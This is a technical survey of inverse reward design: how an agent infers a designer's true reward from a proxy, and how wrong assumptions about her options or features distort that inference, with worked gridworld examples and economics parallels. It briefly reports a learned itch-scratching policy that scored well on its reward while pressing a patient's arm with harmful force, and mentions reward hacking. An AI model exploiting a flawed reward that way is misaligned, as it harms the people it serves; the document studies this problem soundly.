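# Inferring a reward from a designer's signals when the assumed options or features are wrong

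## How an agent reads a designer's reward function as evidence

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each situation that an artificial agent can reach, and the agent searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. The function a designer writes, called the proxy reward, may differ from the true reward, which would express what she wants in every environment the agent could meet. Inverse reward design (IRD) addresses this difference by having the agent treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward. The agent infers a probability distribution over the goals that could have led the designer to write that proxy. To do this, it needs a model of the designer, and it can easily be wrong about which reward functions she could have written instead and which features of the world her goal can depend on.

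Designers mostly work by trial and error. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth, Knox and colleagues, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), 92% reported that they had arrived at their latest reward function that way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes the same practice. For all eight publications whose design process was shared, the researchers had started with a weighted sum of measured quantities, then changed the weights or the quantities until the learned driving satisfied them. Language models now do part of this work. The systems compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) have a model propose reward code, train agents on it, score the results and revise. (That paper abbreviates "iterative reward design" as IRD, which was already the abbreviation for inverse reward design.) Most of the machine-written functions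 are also weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients.

The loop ends when the behaviour looks good enough in the cases the designer has checked, which can be a low standard. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a simple gridworld, and 53% wrote a reward function whose optimal behaviour differed significantly from what they intended. Automation has not removed the problem. In the 2026 comparison, one learned policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

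### Alice and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that the literature keeps returning to. Alice, an engineer, is building a robot called Rob that has to travel to a target. She expects it to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. The function works in the environment she has in mind while writing it, which is called the training environment. Rob then reaches lava, which its perception system has never encountered, and the terrain label comes out meaningless. The reward computed from that label is arbitrary, so Rob may well drive into the lava.

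Alice's reward function worked in the environment she wrote it for. That environment had no lava, so Rob would have taken exactly the same path if she had added a heavy penalty for lava. Its absence from the function is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava, but an agent that follows the function literally acts as if she were.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a version without physical danger. Alice wants an agent to buy cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. Her first reward function counts only the price, and the agent buys a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the agent buys the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten overnight legs because the agent never wrongly picked a flight with one during training, but it does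 on its next purchase. Even a person who saw the finished function could not work out how much Alice would pay to avoid an overnight leg.

IRD assumes that the better a proxy's behaviour in the training environment scores under the designer's true reward, the more likely she is to write that proxy. The agent can then work out which true rewards would make the proxy it received a sensible choice.

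### The likelihood and the posterior

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions an agent passes through. A feature is a measurable property of a state or trajectory, such as the number of steps taken or grass cells crossed. Adding up each feature along a trajectory gives its feature counts, a list of numbers written φ. In the basic model, the true reward is a weighted sum of these counts, w·φ, and the agent does not know the weights, w. The agent's hypothesis space is the set of true rewards it considers possible.

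The choice set is the set of options from which the designer really chose, in this case the proxy rewards that she could have written. The agent cannot observe it and has to work with an assumed choice set, C. For every option c in C it solves a planning problem: how would an agent with reward c behave in the training environment, and what feature counts φ(c) would that behaviour produce on average? It then assumes that a designer with true weights w picks c with probability

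P(c | w) = exp(β w·φ(c)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The numerator grows with the true reward that the option's behaviour earns. β is the rationality parameter, which sets how strongly the agent assumes the designer to favour better options. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows the best option becomes a near certainty.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the exponential as follows. Suppose a person settles for an option that is good enough, so that her reward is on average ε below the best available. Of all the probability distributions over her choices that fit this assumption, the exponential one adds the least further information. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger ε means a smaller β.

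Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior, the agent's distribution over true rewards after it has seen the proxy c:

P(w | c) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(c)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(c′)).

The fraction is the same as before, but now the proxy stays fixed while w varies, so the denominator differs between hypotheses and the agent cannot drop it. The denominator lets the agent compare the proxy the designer wrote with the others she might have written. Under some weights, all of them would score highly, so a high score for the one she wrote is not evidence for those weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to how people understand speech. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, since the speaker could have said "all".

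The denominator is also hard to compute, because each term requires solving a planning problem and the designer may have had infinitely many options. One approximation samples a finite number of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all trajectories. In this version, the agent works out the feature counts of the proxy's behaviour and infers the reward as if an expert had given it β demonstrations with those counts, so a higher β means a larger imaginary data set.

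The hypothesis space can differ greatly from the choice set. Mindermann and colleagues let a simulated designer choose only among linear proxies and still recovered a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms. This was possible because the inference uses the behaviour that a proxy produces, not its form.

### One inference worked through

Suppose a strip of grass lies between Rob and the target. Rob can cross one grass cell or walk round, which takes 3 more steps. Each step lowers the reward by 1, and a grass cell lowers it by as much as g steps. The agent is trying to infer g. Suppose also that Alice had a choice of two proxy reward functions, one that makes Rob cross the grass and one that makes it walk round, and that she wrote the first.

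If the crossing path takes n steps, its true reward is −n − g, while the path round earns −n − 3. Put both into the likelihood and n cancels:

P(crossing proxy | g) = exp(β(−n − g)) / [exp(β(−n − g)) + exp(β(−n − 3))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3 − g))).

This is the logistic function of β(3 − g), an S-shaped curve that runs from near 0 to near 1. It equals one half at g = 3, where the two paths are equally good. Suppose the agent initially considers every whole number from 0 to 6 equally likely for g.

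| Cost of a grass cell, g | Probability of Alice's choice, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 27% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 21% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.27 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1% | under 0.1% |

The agent has learned that the penalty for grass is probably less than 3 steps. At β = 1, the probability of this rises from 43% to 73%. The agent has learned much less about which value below 3 is correct. At β = 5, the values 0, 1 and 2 are almost equally probable, because a designer with any of these penalties in mind would have wanted Rob to cross.

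The agent also ignores the exact number Alice wrote down. Grass penalties of 0.5 and 2.5 in her proxy both send Rob across the grass, so they produce the same feature counts and the same posterior. The agent learns nothing about lava, because neither path touches any. Whatever weight a hypothesis puts on lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator, so the posterior over that weight equals the prior. This result is correct, and it is useful because an agent that represents its uncertainty about lava can plan cautiously around it.

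Evidence from more environments narrows the agent's estimate of the true reward. Engineers often revise a reward when it fails in a new environment, and He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, treat each version as evidence that holds only for the environments it was written for. When one proxy has to serve several environments, the exponent adds up the true reward that the proxy earns in each. If the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, the agent updates on them one after another. Suppose Alice writes a second proxy for a place where crossing the grass saves only 1 step, and Rob walks round under that proxy. At β = 1, the most probable cost of grass is now 2, and the probability that grass costs nothing falls from 27% to 12%.

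These inferences depend on β, and overestimating it can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose g is really 5 and Alice wrote the crossing proxy by mistake. At β = 1, the agent gives such a mistake a probability of 12%, so it still treats the true value as plausible. At β = 5, the probability drops to about 1 in 22,000, and the agent all but rules the true value out. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, that after a suboptimal choice the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the chooser is flawless, the true reward remains among the best-fitting hypotheses at any β. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available.

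### The same form for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

Instead of writing a reward function, Alice could have steered Rob across the grass by hand, or looked at both paths on a screen and pointed to that one. The agent would compute the same posterior if it assumed the same two options and the same β.

Jeon and colleagues generalised this observation into a scheme called reward-rational choice. A designer signal is anything a person supplies that bears on the true reward, and the scheme treats each signal as a choice from a set of options that roughly maximises that reward. Since people often choose things that are not trajectories, such as a push or a sentence, the scheme uses a grounding function to map each option to the robot behaviour it stands for.

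| Signal | Options in the choice set | Behaviour that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's planned trajectory, smoothly deformed by the push |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function she could have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |

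The likelihood given above applies to all four rows once the behaviour is filled in. The agent sees the whole choice set only in a comparison. For the other signals the set is implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the agent may assume the wrong set and therefore infer a worse reward.

A common form also lets an agent combine signals by multiplying their likelihoods, provided each signal depends only on the true reward. In a worked case with a robot arm, Jeon and colleagues started from 1,371 candidate weightings of three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a person). A proxy with equal weights gave the right motion in two training environments, but many of the candidates it did not rule out misbehaved in two test environments. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison ruled out the remaining bad candidates. The case assumes a person who makes no mistakes.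 *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also combines a proxy with human preferences, but does not use this posterior. People compare trajectories of an agent trained on the proxy with those of a reference policy, and the method then lowers the proxy reward only where it was wrongly high.

Researchers have studied wrong choice sets and missing features mostly with demonstrations and corrections, and seldom with designers' proxies. Because these signals share a form, an error in the assumed options enters the same sum whichever signal the agent received. A failure found with demonstrations is therefore a good reason to look for the same failure with proxies, but a much weaker guide to how large it will be, partly because people are better at giving some signals than others. Ghosal and colleagues had seven users answer comparisons and give demonstrations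 through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β to each user's own data, instead of using the usual default of 1, improved the inference from demonstrations. It mattered less for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. The experiments did not include proxy rewards, so they do not show which β suits a professional reward designer.

Designers may also not choose in the way the model supposes. Booth and colleagues see their study as support for IRD's starting point, since their experts' reward functions were plainly better read as observations about a goal than as definitions of it. But the experts tended to weigh individual states and actions against one another, whereas the designer in the IRD model judges whole behaviours. And 68% of them had fitted their reward function to the learning algorithm or settings they were using. This matters for φ(c), because an agent that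 computes a proxy's behaviour with a different planner from the one Alice watched may infer that she approved of behaviour she never saw.

### Where the two assumptions sit in the formula

The denominator of the posterior sums over the options the agent assumes the designer had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gave the name "choice set misspecification" to cases where the person chose from a different set than the one the agent assumes. The agent can then still correctly compute how good the chosen proxy's behaviour would be under each hypothesis, but it compares that behaviour with the wrong alternatives.

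The features φ appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and each weight can act only on a feature count that φ includes. If φ has no entry that registers what the designer cares about, no w in the hypothesis space can reward or penalise it, however many proxies she writes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit with an example from their own gridworld. If they had described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would have represented the true reward well. Further signals would then only have shifted probability among wrong weightings.

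## Stating the designer's options, and what a wrong set does

In general, the agent cannot infer both Alice's goal and the other reward functions she could have written from her choices alone. The underlying result, published by Armstrong and Mindermann in 2018 and cited in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is that behaviour alone does not generally determine both a person's reward function and the process by which she turns it into behaviour. A method has to assume that process, including the options Alice chose from, or learn it from other data.

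Economists have the same difficulty with shoppers. If a shopper considered everything on the shelf, we can infer that she prefers what she bought to the rest. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) explains that this inference fails when nobody knows which options she considered, because her purchase depends on both those options and her preferences.

### Three sets the agent could assume

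The agent could assume that Alice could have written any reward function in a parametric family, such as all weighted sums of the features. The exact IRD formula uses this set. It is easy to state and leaves out little that she could have written with those features, but by using it the agent assumes that she rejected many functions she never considered.

The agent could instead assume that the designer chose only among the drafts she tried. Most designers work by trial and error, so the drafts are the reward functions whose behaviour they have seen, and a project's version history may still contain them. The flight example has two drafts, one with the price alone and one with a penalty for layovers, so the agent has only two planning problems to solve.

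A third approach is to ignore reward functions and assume that Alice chose among all possible trajectories, as if she had steered the robot herself.

Even for a single push on a robot arm, researchers must decide which options to assume the person had. Jeon and colleagues point out that the agent can compare the improved trajectory with only the robot's original one, instead of comparing the push with every other possible push.

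The two approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer for the denominator look like computational shortcuts, but they also make different assumptions about Alice's options. In the sampling version, the denominator Z(w) has one term besides those for the randomly drawn proxies cᵢ:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β w·φ(w)) + Σ exp(β w·φ(cᵢ)),

where φ(w) stands for the feature counts that result from optimising the hypothesis w itself. (The published formula prints this extra term without the exponential, apparently by mistake.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added the term because it helped in practice. It amounts to an assumption that, whatever Alice wants, she could have written exactly that down. If she lacked the time or the vocabulary to do so, and nothing else she could write produced behaviour as good, the agent is comparing her proxy with an option she never had.

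The trajectory approximation uses

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β,

where ξ runs over all trajectories. These include paths that no sensible reward function would produce, such as one that doubles back on itself for no reason.

Adding one path to the agent's assumed options in the grass example changes the inference. When the only options were to cross one grass cell or walk round it, zero was the most probable cost of grass, at 27% (with β = 1). Now suppose the agent also assumes a path through two grass cells that takes as many steps as the path through one. If grass cost nothing, the two paths would be equally good, so the choice of the one-cell path suggests that grass costs something. The probability of zero cost falls to 18%, and costs of 1 and 2 become the most probable, at 24% each. This inference is sound if Alice could have had the two-cell path and passed it over, but not if neither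 of her drafts ever produced it, because then she never decided against it.

The trajectory version also uses β differently. It imagines β separate demonstrations, each chosen with rationality 1, whereas the exact version has one choice made with rationality β. With only the two original paths and β = 5, costs of 0, 1 and 2 were almost equally probable in the exact version, but the trajectory version gives them probabilities of 50%, 34% and 13%. They differ because five careless choices that all favour crossing suggest that it is much better than walking round, while one careful choice shows only that it is better.

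The original experiments don't show which version describes a designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew some of the proxies at random and set the rest themselves, so the experiments didn't involve a working designer's options.

### Options that are nearly the same

A parametric family contains many functions that produce the same behaviour. Suppose the agent assumes that Alice chose from four grass penalties: 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Rob crosses the grass with any of the three lowest penalties and walks round it with the highest. If every function counts as a separate option, the denominator contains the crossing path three times. This makes Alice's choice less surprising, and the probability that the true penalty for grass is less than 3 steps is 63%, compared with 73% when the agent counted each path once. If the list had contained one crossing penalty and three that sent Rob round, the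 same choice would have raised the probability to 83%. Alice's behaviour and the evidence about her goal are the same in all three cases, so the probabilities differ only because the agent's list contains different numbers of copies of each path.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues examined this problem for trajectories in *LESS is More* (2020). The exponential choice model, often called the Boltzmann model, comes from the study of choices between distinct options. If two equally good paths lead to a goal, one on the left and one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right, almost identical to the one already there, lowers the probability of going left to 0.25.

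People did not behave that way in a small online study. Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw one good path on the left and three similar ones on the right, and 41% went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23%. LESS, the alternative proposed by Bobu and colleagues, predicted 47.5%, which was not significantly different from the result. With 37 people in the second group, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the study is much better evidence against the Boltzmann prediction than for the exact LESS figure.

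LESS divides each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many other options have similar features, so three exact copies share the weight of a single option. In the grass example, the agent would count each path once, however many penalties produce it.

Without such a correction, the strength of an inference depends on how many options are similar to the demonstrated behaviour. Bobu and colleagues found that the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration with many similar options, because the denominator contains many alternatives that are about as good, and too much from a demonstration with few. When the agent combines several demonstrations, the ones with few similar options can outweigh the others.

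They also let 12 people guide a robot arm and ran the inference repeatedly, each time with a different random sample of alternative trajectories in the denominator. In a task that required keeping a coffee mug away from a laptop, the Boltzmann posterior varied more from sample to sample than the LESS posterior when the samples held 10, 30 or 100 trajectories. At 300 and 1,000 there was no clear difference. But when the agent pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the LESS results varied more than the Boltzmann results at the smallest sample size. The choice of sample matters for IRD's sampling approximation too, since a small random sample of proxies can by chance contain more copies of one behaviour than of another.

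Whether an agent should remove duplicates depends on how designers err. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, each model inferred goals better from demonstrations it had generated itself. Their human participants chose between paths drawn on a screen, but a designer who types numbers into a reward function might choose a penalty that leads to crossing more often simply because more numbers lead to crossing. In that case, the duplicates would belong in the sum.

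Similar options can distort inference even when the agent sees every choice set. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm fits a reward function to their preferences. The standard algorithm ranks answers by their average win rate against the others in the data. If people disagree about what is good, adding near-copies of one answer shifts those averages and changes the learned reward. Procaccia and colleagues prove that giving less weight to answers that resemble many others prevents large changes. The problem they address is an unbalanced data set rather than hidden options, but their remedy is close to the one in LESS.

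### Five ways for the set to be wrong

Duplicates distort the weight of real options. The agent can also assume options the designer did not have, or miss some that she did. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

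They classify such errors by a letter and a number. The letter depends on the best option, the one that earns the most true reward of all the options in either set. It is A if the designer could have picked that option, and B if she could not but the agent believes she could. The number is 1 if the assumed set is part of the real set, 2 if it contains the whole real set and more, and 3 if the two sets overlap and each has options the other lacks. Class B1 does not exist, because an assumed set that lies entirely inside the real one cannot contain an option the designer lacked.

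An A1 error could arise if Alice, the designer, knows a way of writing rewards that the agent's list leaves out. An A2 error would arise if the agent considers every possible set of weights but Alice only tries sets of round numbers, one of which gives the best behaviour. The error falls under B2 or B3 if the agent assumes that Alice can write a reward function that gives the best behaviour, but she can't.

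The classification excludes choices that the agent assumed were impossible. If Alice writes a function that isn't on the agent's list, the agent can immediately infer that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it then fall back on a safe default.

They tested the classes with simulated demonstrations rather than proxy rewards, in four 20 × 20 gridworlds with scattered lava. The true reward combined a weight for lava, a fixed bonus for the goal and a constant amount for each step. The list of possible demonstrations contained every path that was optimal under at least one reward in the hypothesis space. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of real and assumed sets in each gridworld, for a total of 24 cases per class. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration in her real set. The agent then inferred the reward from it twice, once with the real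 set and once with the assumed set, and planned for the average reward under each posterior.

Regret in this experiment is the true reward earned by the plan from the correct set of options, minus the true reward earned by the plan from the wrong set. The baseline is therefore an agent with the correct set, not one that knows the true reward. Regret can be negative, because a wrong set can happen to push the agent towards the true reward. Zero regret means only that the two plans earn the same true reward, which may still be low.

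| Class | Assumed set compared with the real set | Could the person pick the best option? | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A part of it | Yes | Too high | 0.04 (0.49) |
| A2 | All of it and more | Yes | Too low | −0.04 (0.49) |
| A3 | Overlapping | Yes | Too high | −0.001 (0.60) |
| B2 | All of it and more | No | Too low | 0.228 (0.64) |
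| B3 | Overlapping | No | No clear tendency | 2.059 (6.38) |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so a wrong set often left the agent's behaviour as good as before. The averages differ because of a minority of cases, especially in B3. The largest regret there was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. That one case accounts for half of B3's total regret, and without it the B3 mean would be about 1.1. The experiment shows that a wrong set can do severe damage in B3, but with 24 cases it gives only a rough idea of how often.

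Freedman and colleagues explain that the agent's inference is most misleading when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set. This cannot happen in A3, where she picks the best option of all. Nor can it happen in B2 if she had at least two options of different value, because the assumed set also contains the one she rejected. In B3, the assumed set may omit every option that was worse than her choice. In one of their examples, all the person's options were bad, and she gave the demonstration that touched slightly less lava. The agent compared it only with shorter paths that touched even less lava, and inferred that she wanted long paths with a lot of lava.

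A fifth gridworld deliberately tested a bias that a real person might have. People tend to assume that a path should end at the goal. The agent treated the goal as one feature among several, so its set of options also included a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The simulated person did not consider this path and gave a long demonstration that went through lava. The agent inferred that she had rejected the lava-free path. Although its only mistake was to assume slightly too many options, its posterior was both too uncertain and badly wrong, with a regret of 0.666.

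### When the errors cancel out

The mean regrets of A1 and A2 are equal and opposite, because swapping the real and assumed choice sets turns any A1 case into an A2 case, and a wrong set that hurts in one case helps by the same amount in the other. Freedman and colleagues use this symmetry to prove a theorem that gives two conditions under which a wrong choice set causes no regret on average.

Let H be the designer's real set and C the assumed one. Write R(S, c) for the true reward the agent earns when it sees the signal c, interprets it as a choice from the set S, and acts on the result. If the designer picks c from H, the regret is

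Regret(H, C) = R(H, c) − R(C, c).

Now swap the sets, so that she chooses from C and the agent assumes H. Suppose she would still pick c. Then

Regret(C, H) = R(C, c) − R(H, c) = −Regret(H, C).

If the pairs (H, C) and (C, H) are equally likely, every regret in the average has a counterpart of equal size and opposite sign, so the expected regret is zero. The same is true of any measure that changes sign when the sets are swapped, including the change in confidence.

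The proof is short and correct, but both of its conditions are hard to meet. Equal likelihood requires the agent to be as likely to miss options as to invent them. A builder who always assumes the full parametric family errs in only one direction, so her errors don't cancel out. The experiment met the equal-likelihood condition by sampling at random from a common list, but people don't model designers that way.

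The designer must also make the same choice from either set. If she always picks the single best option, this holds in all three A classes, because both sets contain that option. The theorem therefore also covers A3, where swapping the two sets in one case produces another A3 case. The measured mean of −0.001 is consistent with the theorem. A designer who sometimes makes mistakes can pick different options from the two sets even when both contain the best one.

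The condition fails completely in the B classes, where the best option in the agent's assumed set is missing from Alice's real set. If the sets were swapped, Alice would choose that option, and the agent, having assumed it was unavailable, would detect its error. Swapping the sets in a harmful B case therefore doesn't produce a helpful one.

### How a dislike of grass can look like a liking for it

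A small example shows how the agent can infer the opposite of what the designer wants. Suppose every reward function Alice can write leads Rob across either 5 or 6 grass cells, and all the routes take equally long. She dislikes grass, so she writes one that leads Rob across 5. The agent uses β = 1 and initially considers it equally likely that each grass cell subtracts 1 from the true reward or adds 1 to it.

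With the correct set, the probability that Alice picks 5 if fewer cells are better is

exp(−5) / [exp(−5) + exp(−6)] = 0.73.

The probability of the designer's signal is 0.73 if fewer cells are better and 0.27 if more are better. The priors are equal and these two probabilities happen to add up to 1, so the posterior probability of "fewer is better" is also 0.73.

Now suppose the agent wrongly believes that she could have had 1, 3 or 5 cells. If fewer were better, she would almost certainly have chosen 1, and the probability of her picking 5 is

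exp(−5) / [exp(−1) + exp(−3) + exp(−5)] = 0.016.

If more were better, the probability would be 0.87. The agent assigns a probability of 0.98 to Alice wanting more grass. This is a B3 error. The sets overlap, the best option is only in the agent's set, and Alice's choice is the worst of the three.

| Options the agent assumes | Probability of choosing 5 if fewer is better | Probability of choosing 5 if more is better | Posterior for "fewer is better" |
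|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 (the real set) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0.016 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 1, 3, 5, 6 | 0.016 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

More evidence of the same kind makes the mistake worse. If Alice makes the same choice in a second garden where she has the same two options, the agent that assumes 1, 3 and 5 raises its probability for "more is better" from 0.98 to 0.9997. A lower β reduces the error. At β = 0.1, this agent gives "more is better" a probability of 0.60 after one choice, but an agent with the correct set also learns very little and gives "fewer is better" only 0.52. A reversal can also mislead an agent that plans for the worst case, because the rewards it samples from the posterior may include few or none that penalise grass.

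Freedman and colleagues advise builders to err on the side of a large assumed set. They argue that this makes B3 errors less likely and A2 errors, for which mean regret was negative, more likely. The third row of the table tests that advice. The agent has added the missing option of 6 cells, so its set now contains everything Alice could have done, and her choice is no longer the worst in it. Yet the agent still gives "more is better" a probability of 0.94. Enlarging the set has turned a B3 error into a B2 error, because the set still includes the options of 1 and 3 cells, which Alice never had.

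In the last row, the agent has also assumed too many options, but the additional ones are 7 and 8 cells. This is an A2 error, and it helps, because the agent credits Alice with rejecting two routes that she would indeed have rejected. (It also raises the agent's confidence, although A2 errors usually lowered it in the gridworlds.)

A short calculation shows what separates the two supersets. If the assumed set C contains the whole of the real set H, then

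P(c | w, C) = P(c | w, H) × π(w),

where π(w) is the probability that a designer with goal w, choosing from C, would pick something that is also in H. The agent's posterior is therefore the correct one multiplied by π(w) and rescaled. When 1 and 3 are the false options, π is 0.02 for "fewer is better" and 0.96 for "more is better", which is enough to overturn the correct conclusion. When the false options are 7 and 8, the values are 0.88 and 0.12. False options shift belief away from every goal that would have made them attractive. To know which additions are safe, the builder would have to know roughly what the designer wants, and that is what the agent is trying to find out.

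The experimental support for erring toward a larger set of options is also weaker than it appears. The mean regret of −0.04 in A2 has a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 cases, so it cannot be distinguished from zero. The gridworld results do support adding any option the designer may really have had, since mean regret was much lower in B2 than in B3. They give no reason to add options she probably did not have, and in the experiment with paths that end at the goal, adding just one such option did harm.

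### What economists found about sets that are too large or too small

*A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) derives the same factor π for the logit model, economists' name for the exponential choice rule. It shows that including options a consumer did not have makes estimates of her preferences inconsistent, meaning that the error does not vanish however much data the researcher collects.

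They also measured the error by simulating a thousand consumers, who each made ten choices between up to five products. The true weight on a product's quality was 2, and the researchers estimated it as if everyone had always had all five products. When 10% of consumers had only four products, the estimate was too low by 0.22 on average. When 30% had only two, it was too low by 1.14. The estimates were too low because consumers appeared to be passing over better products that were not actually available to them. The error also grew with the appeal of the missing products. Letting the weight vary from person to person brought the average close to the truth in only some of the simulations, and only because the estimates then showed differences between consumers who all had the same preferences.

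Such errors can change a ranking as well as a number. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates the market share each brand would have if every buyer considered every brand. In one market, brand K ranks first with 29% when the analysis treats choice sets as known. When the analysis allows for unobserved choice sets, K falls to 10% and brand O ranks first with 50%.

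These studies use many choices by many people, whereas an agent may have a single proxy from a single designer. The sizes of the errors therefore do not carry over to reward design, but the algebra still applies because both fields use the same formula.

Economists consider it less harmful to leave real options out of the assumed set than to add false ones. When β is very large, the designer's choice amounts to a list of inequalities, each stating that the chosen option is at least as good as another option in the set. Leaving out a real option removes a true inequality, so the agent learns less, but adding a false option can introduce a false inequality that rules out the true reward.

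With a moderate β, a small set is safe only if the inference accounts for how the set was selected. Daniel McFadden's original 1978 result requires a correction for this. For each option j in the subset D, the researcher must add to its value the logarithm of the probability of ending up with D if the person had chosen j. The correction cancels out only if this probability is the same for every option in D. For example, it cancels out if the researcher takes the chosen option and adds two others at random from the nine that remain, since the probability is then 1/36 whichever option was chosen. Crawford and colleagues had stated in their survey that any subset of the real options would do. Guevara (2022) showed in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* that this is generally incorrect. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) accepted the point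 in a published *Correction* and tightened their definitions, though they note that their simulated estimates had held up well even with the faulty definitions.

This condition is a problem for an agent that assumes Alice's only options were the drafts she tried, because she stops when a draft satisfies her. If the price-only function had been good enough for buying flights, she would never have written the one with a layover penalty, so the probability of a list with two drafts would be zero. McFadden's correction therefore removes the price-only draft from the sum, leaving nothing to compare her final choice with. Her decision to carry on after seeing what the price-only function did is still informative. To use that information, the agent could model each revision as a choice between keeping the current draft and writing another, which requires an assumption about how much better she expected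 the next one to be.

*Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (Guevara, 2026) uses a person's past choices in place of her hidden set of options, treating them as random draws from that set. If the options, their qualities and her preferences all stay the same, the resulting estimates approach the truth as the number of people and the number of past choices both grow. In simulations, five past choices seemed to be enough. The method failed when the qualities of the options changed between choices. For a designer, the quality of a proxy is the behaviour it produces, which changes whenever she moves to a new training environment. The functions she wrote for earlier projects are therefore a doubtful guide to her options in the current one.

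### Being uncertain about the set

The agent can consider several possible choice sets instead of committing to one. Crawford and colleagues describe an approach, dating back to Charles Manski in 1977, in which the researcher assigns a probability to each possible set and averages over them. In the grass example, suppose the agent considers it equally likely that Alice could choose from 5 and 6 cells or from 1, 3, 5 and 6. Averaging the two likelihoods gives a probability of 0.37 that she picks 5 if fewer cells are better, and 0.26 if more are better. The posterior for "fewer is better" is 0.59. This is less than the 0.73 that the correct set would have given, but the agent no longer concludes the opposite of the truth. The probability that 1 and 3 were unavailable also rises from 50% to 78%, because Alice would be unlikely to choose 5 if 1, 3 and 6 were all available.

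The result depends on the probabilities that the builder assigns to the sets, and no amount of data from Alice's choices is guaranteed to correct them. The computation also grows quickly, since ten possible options have 1,024 subsets. A builder can avoid guessing the choice set by letting the designer pick from a displayed menu. If the reward function has already been written, the builder can at least ask the designer which alternatives she considered, though Guevara warns that people misremember this. The most useful options to ask about are those that would have been much better than her choice under some plausible goal, because they are the most likely to reverse the inference if she never had them.

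## Choosing the features, and what happens when one is left out

An agent that knows every reward function Alice could have written will still misread her choice if its features cannot describe what she wanted. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes on a robot arm because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot takes the table into account only to avoid hitting it. Its model of what she might care about does not include distance to the table, so the robot has to explain the push by some feature the model does include.

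Keeping a full posterior instead of a single best guess does not prevent this. Bobu and colleagues point out that a posterior shows which hypotheses are more likely, but not whether any of them is correct.

### Four errors in a list of features

In the cup example, the missing feature is the robot's distance from the table. The robot could compute this distance, but the person who built the model did not include it.

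A feature can also be present but too coarse to distinguish two states that the designer values differently. Suppose Rob's camera labels all bare soil as a dirt path, and Alice has just sown grass on one patch of it. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyse this problem, which they call "state aliasing", in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. Two histories can end in the same observation and still imply different expected rewards. If Rob watched Alice sow the patch, it may be 90% sure that the soil is a seedbed. If driving over a seedbed is as bad as 10 extra steps, the expected penalty is 9 steps. For soil with no such history, the probability may be 1% and the expected penalty 0.1 steps. A reward computed from the current camera image alone must give both patches the same number.

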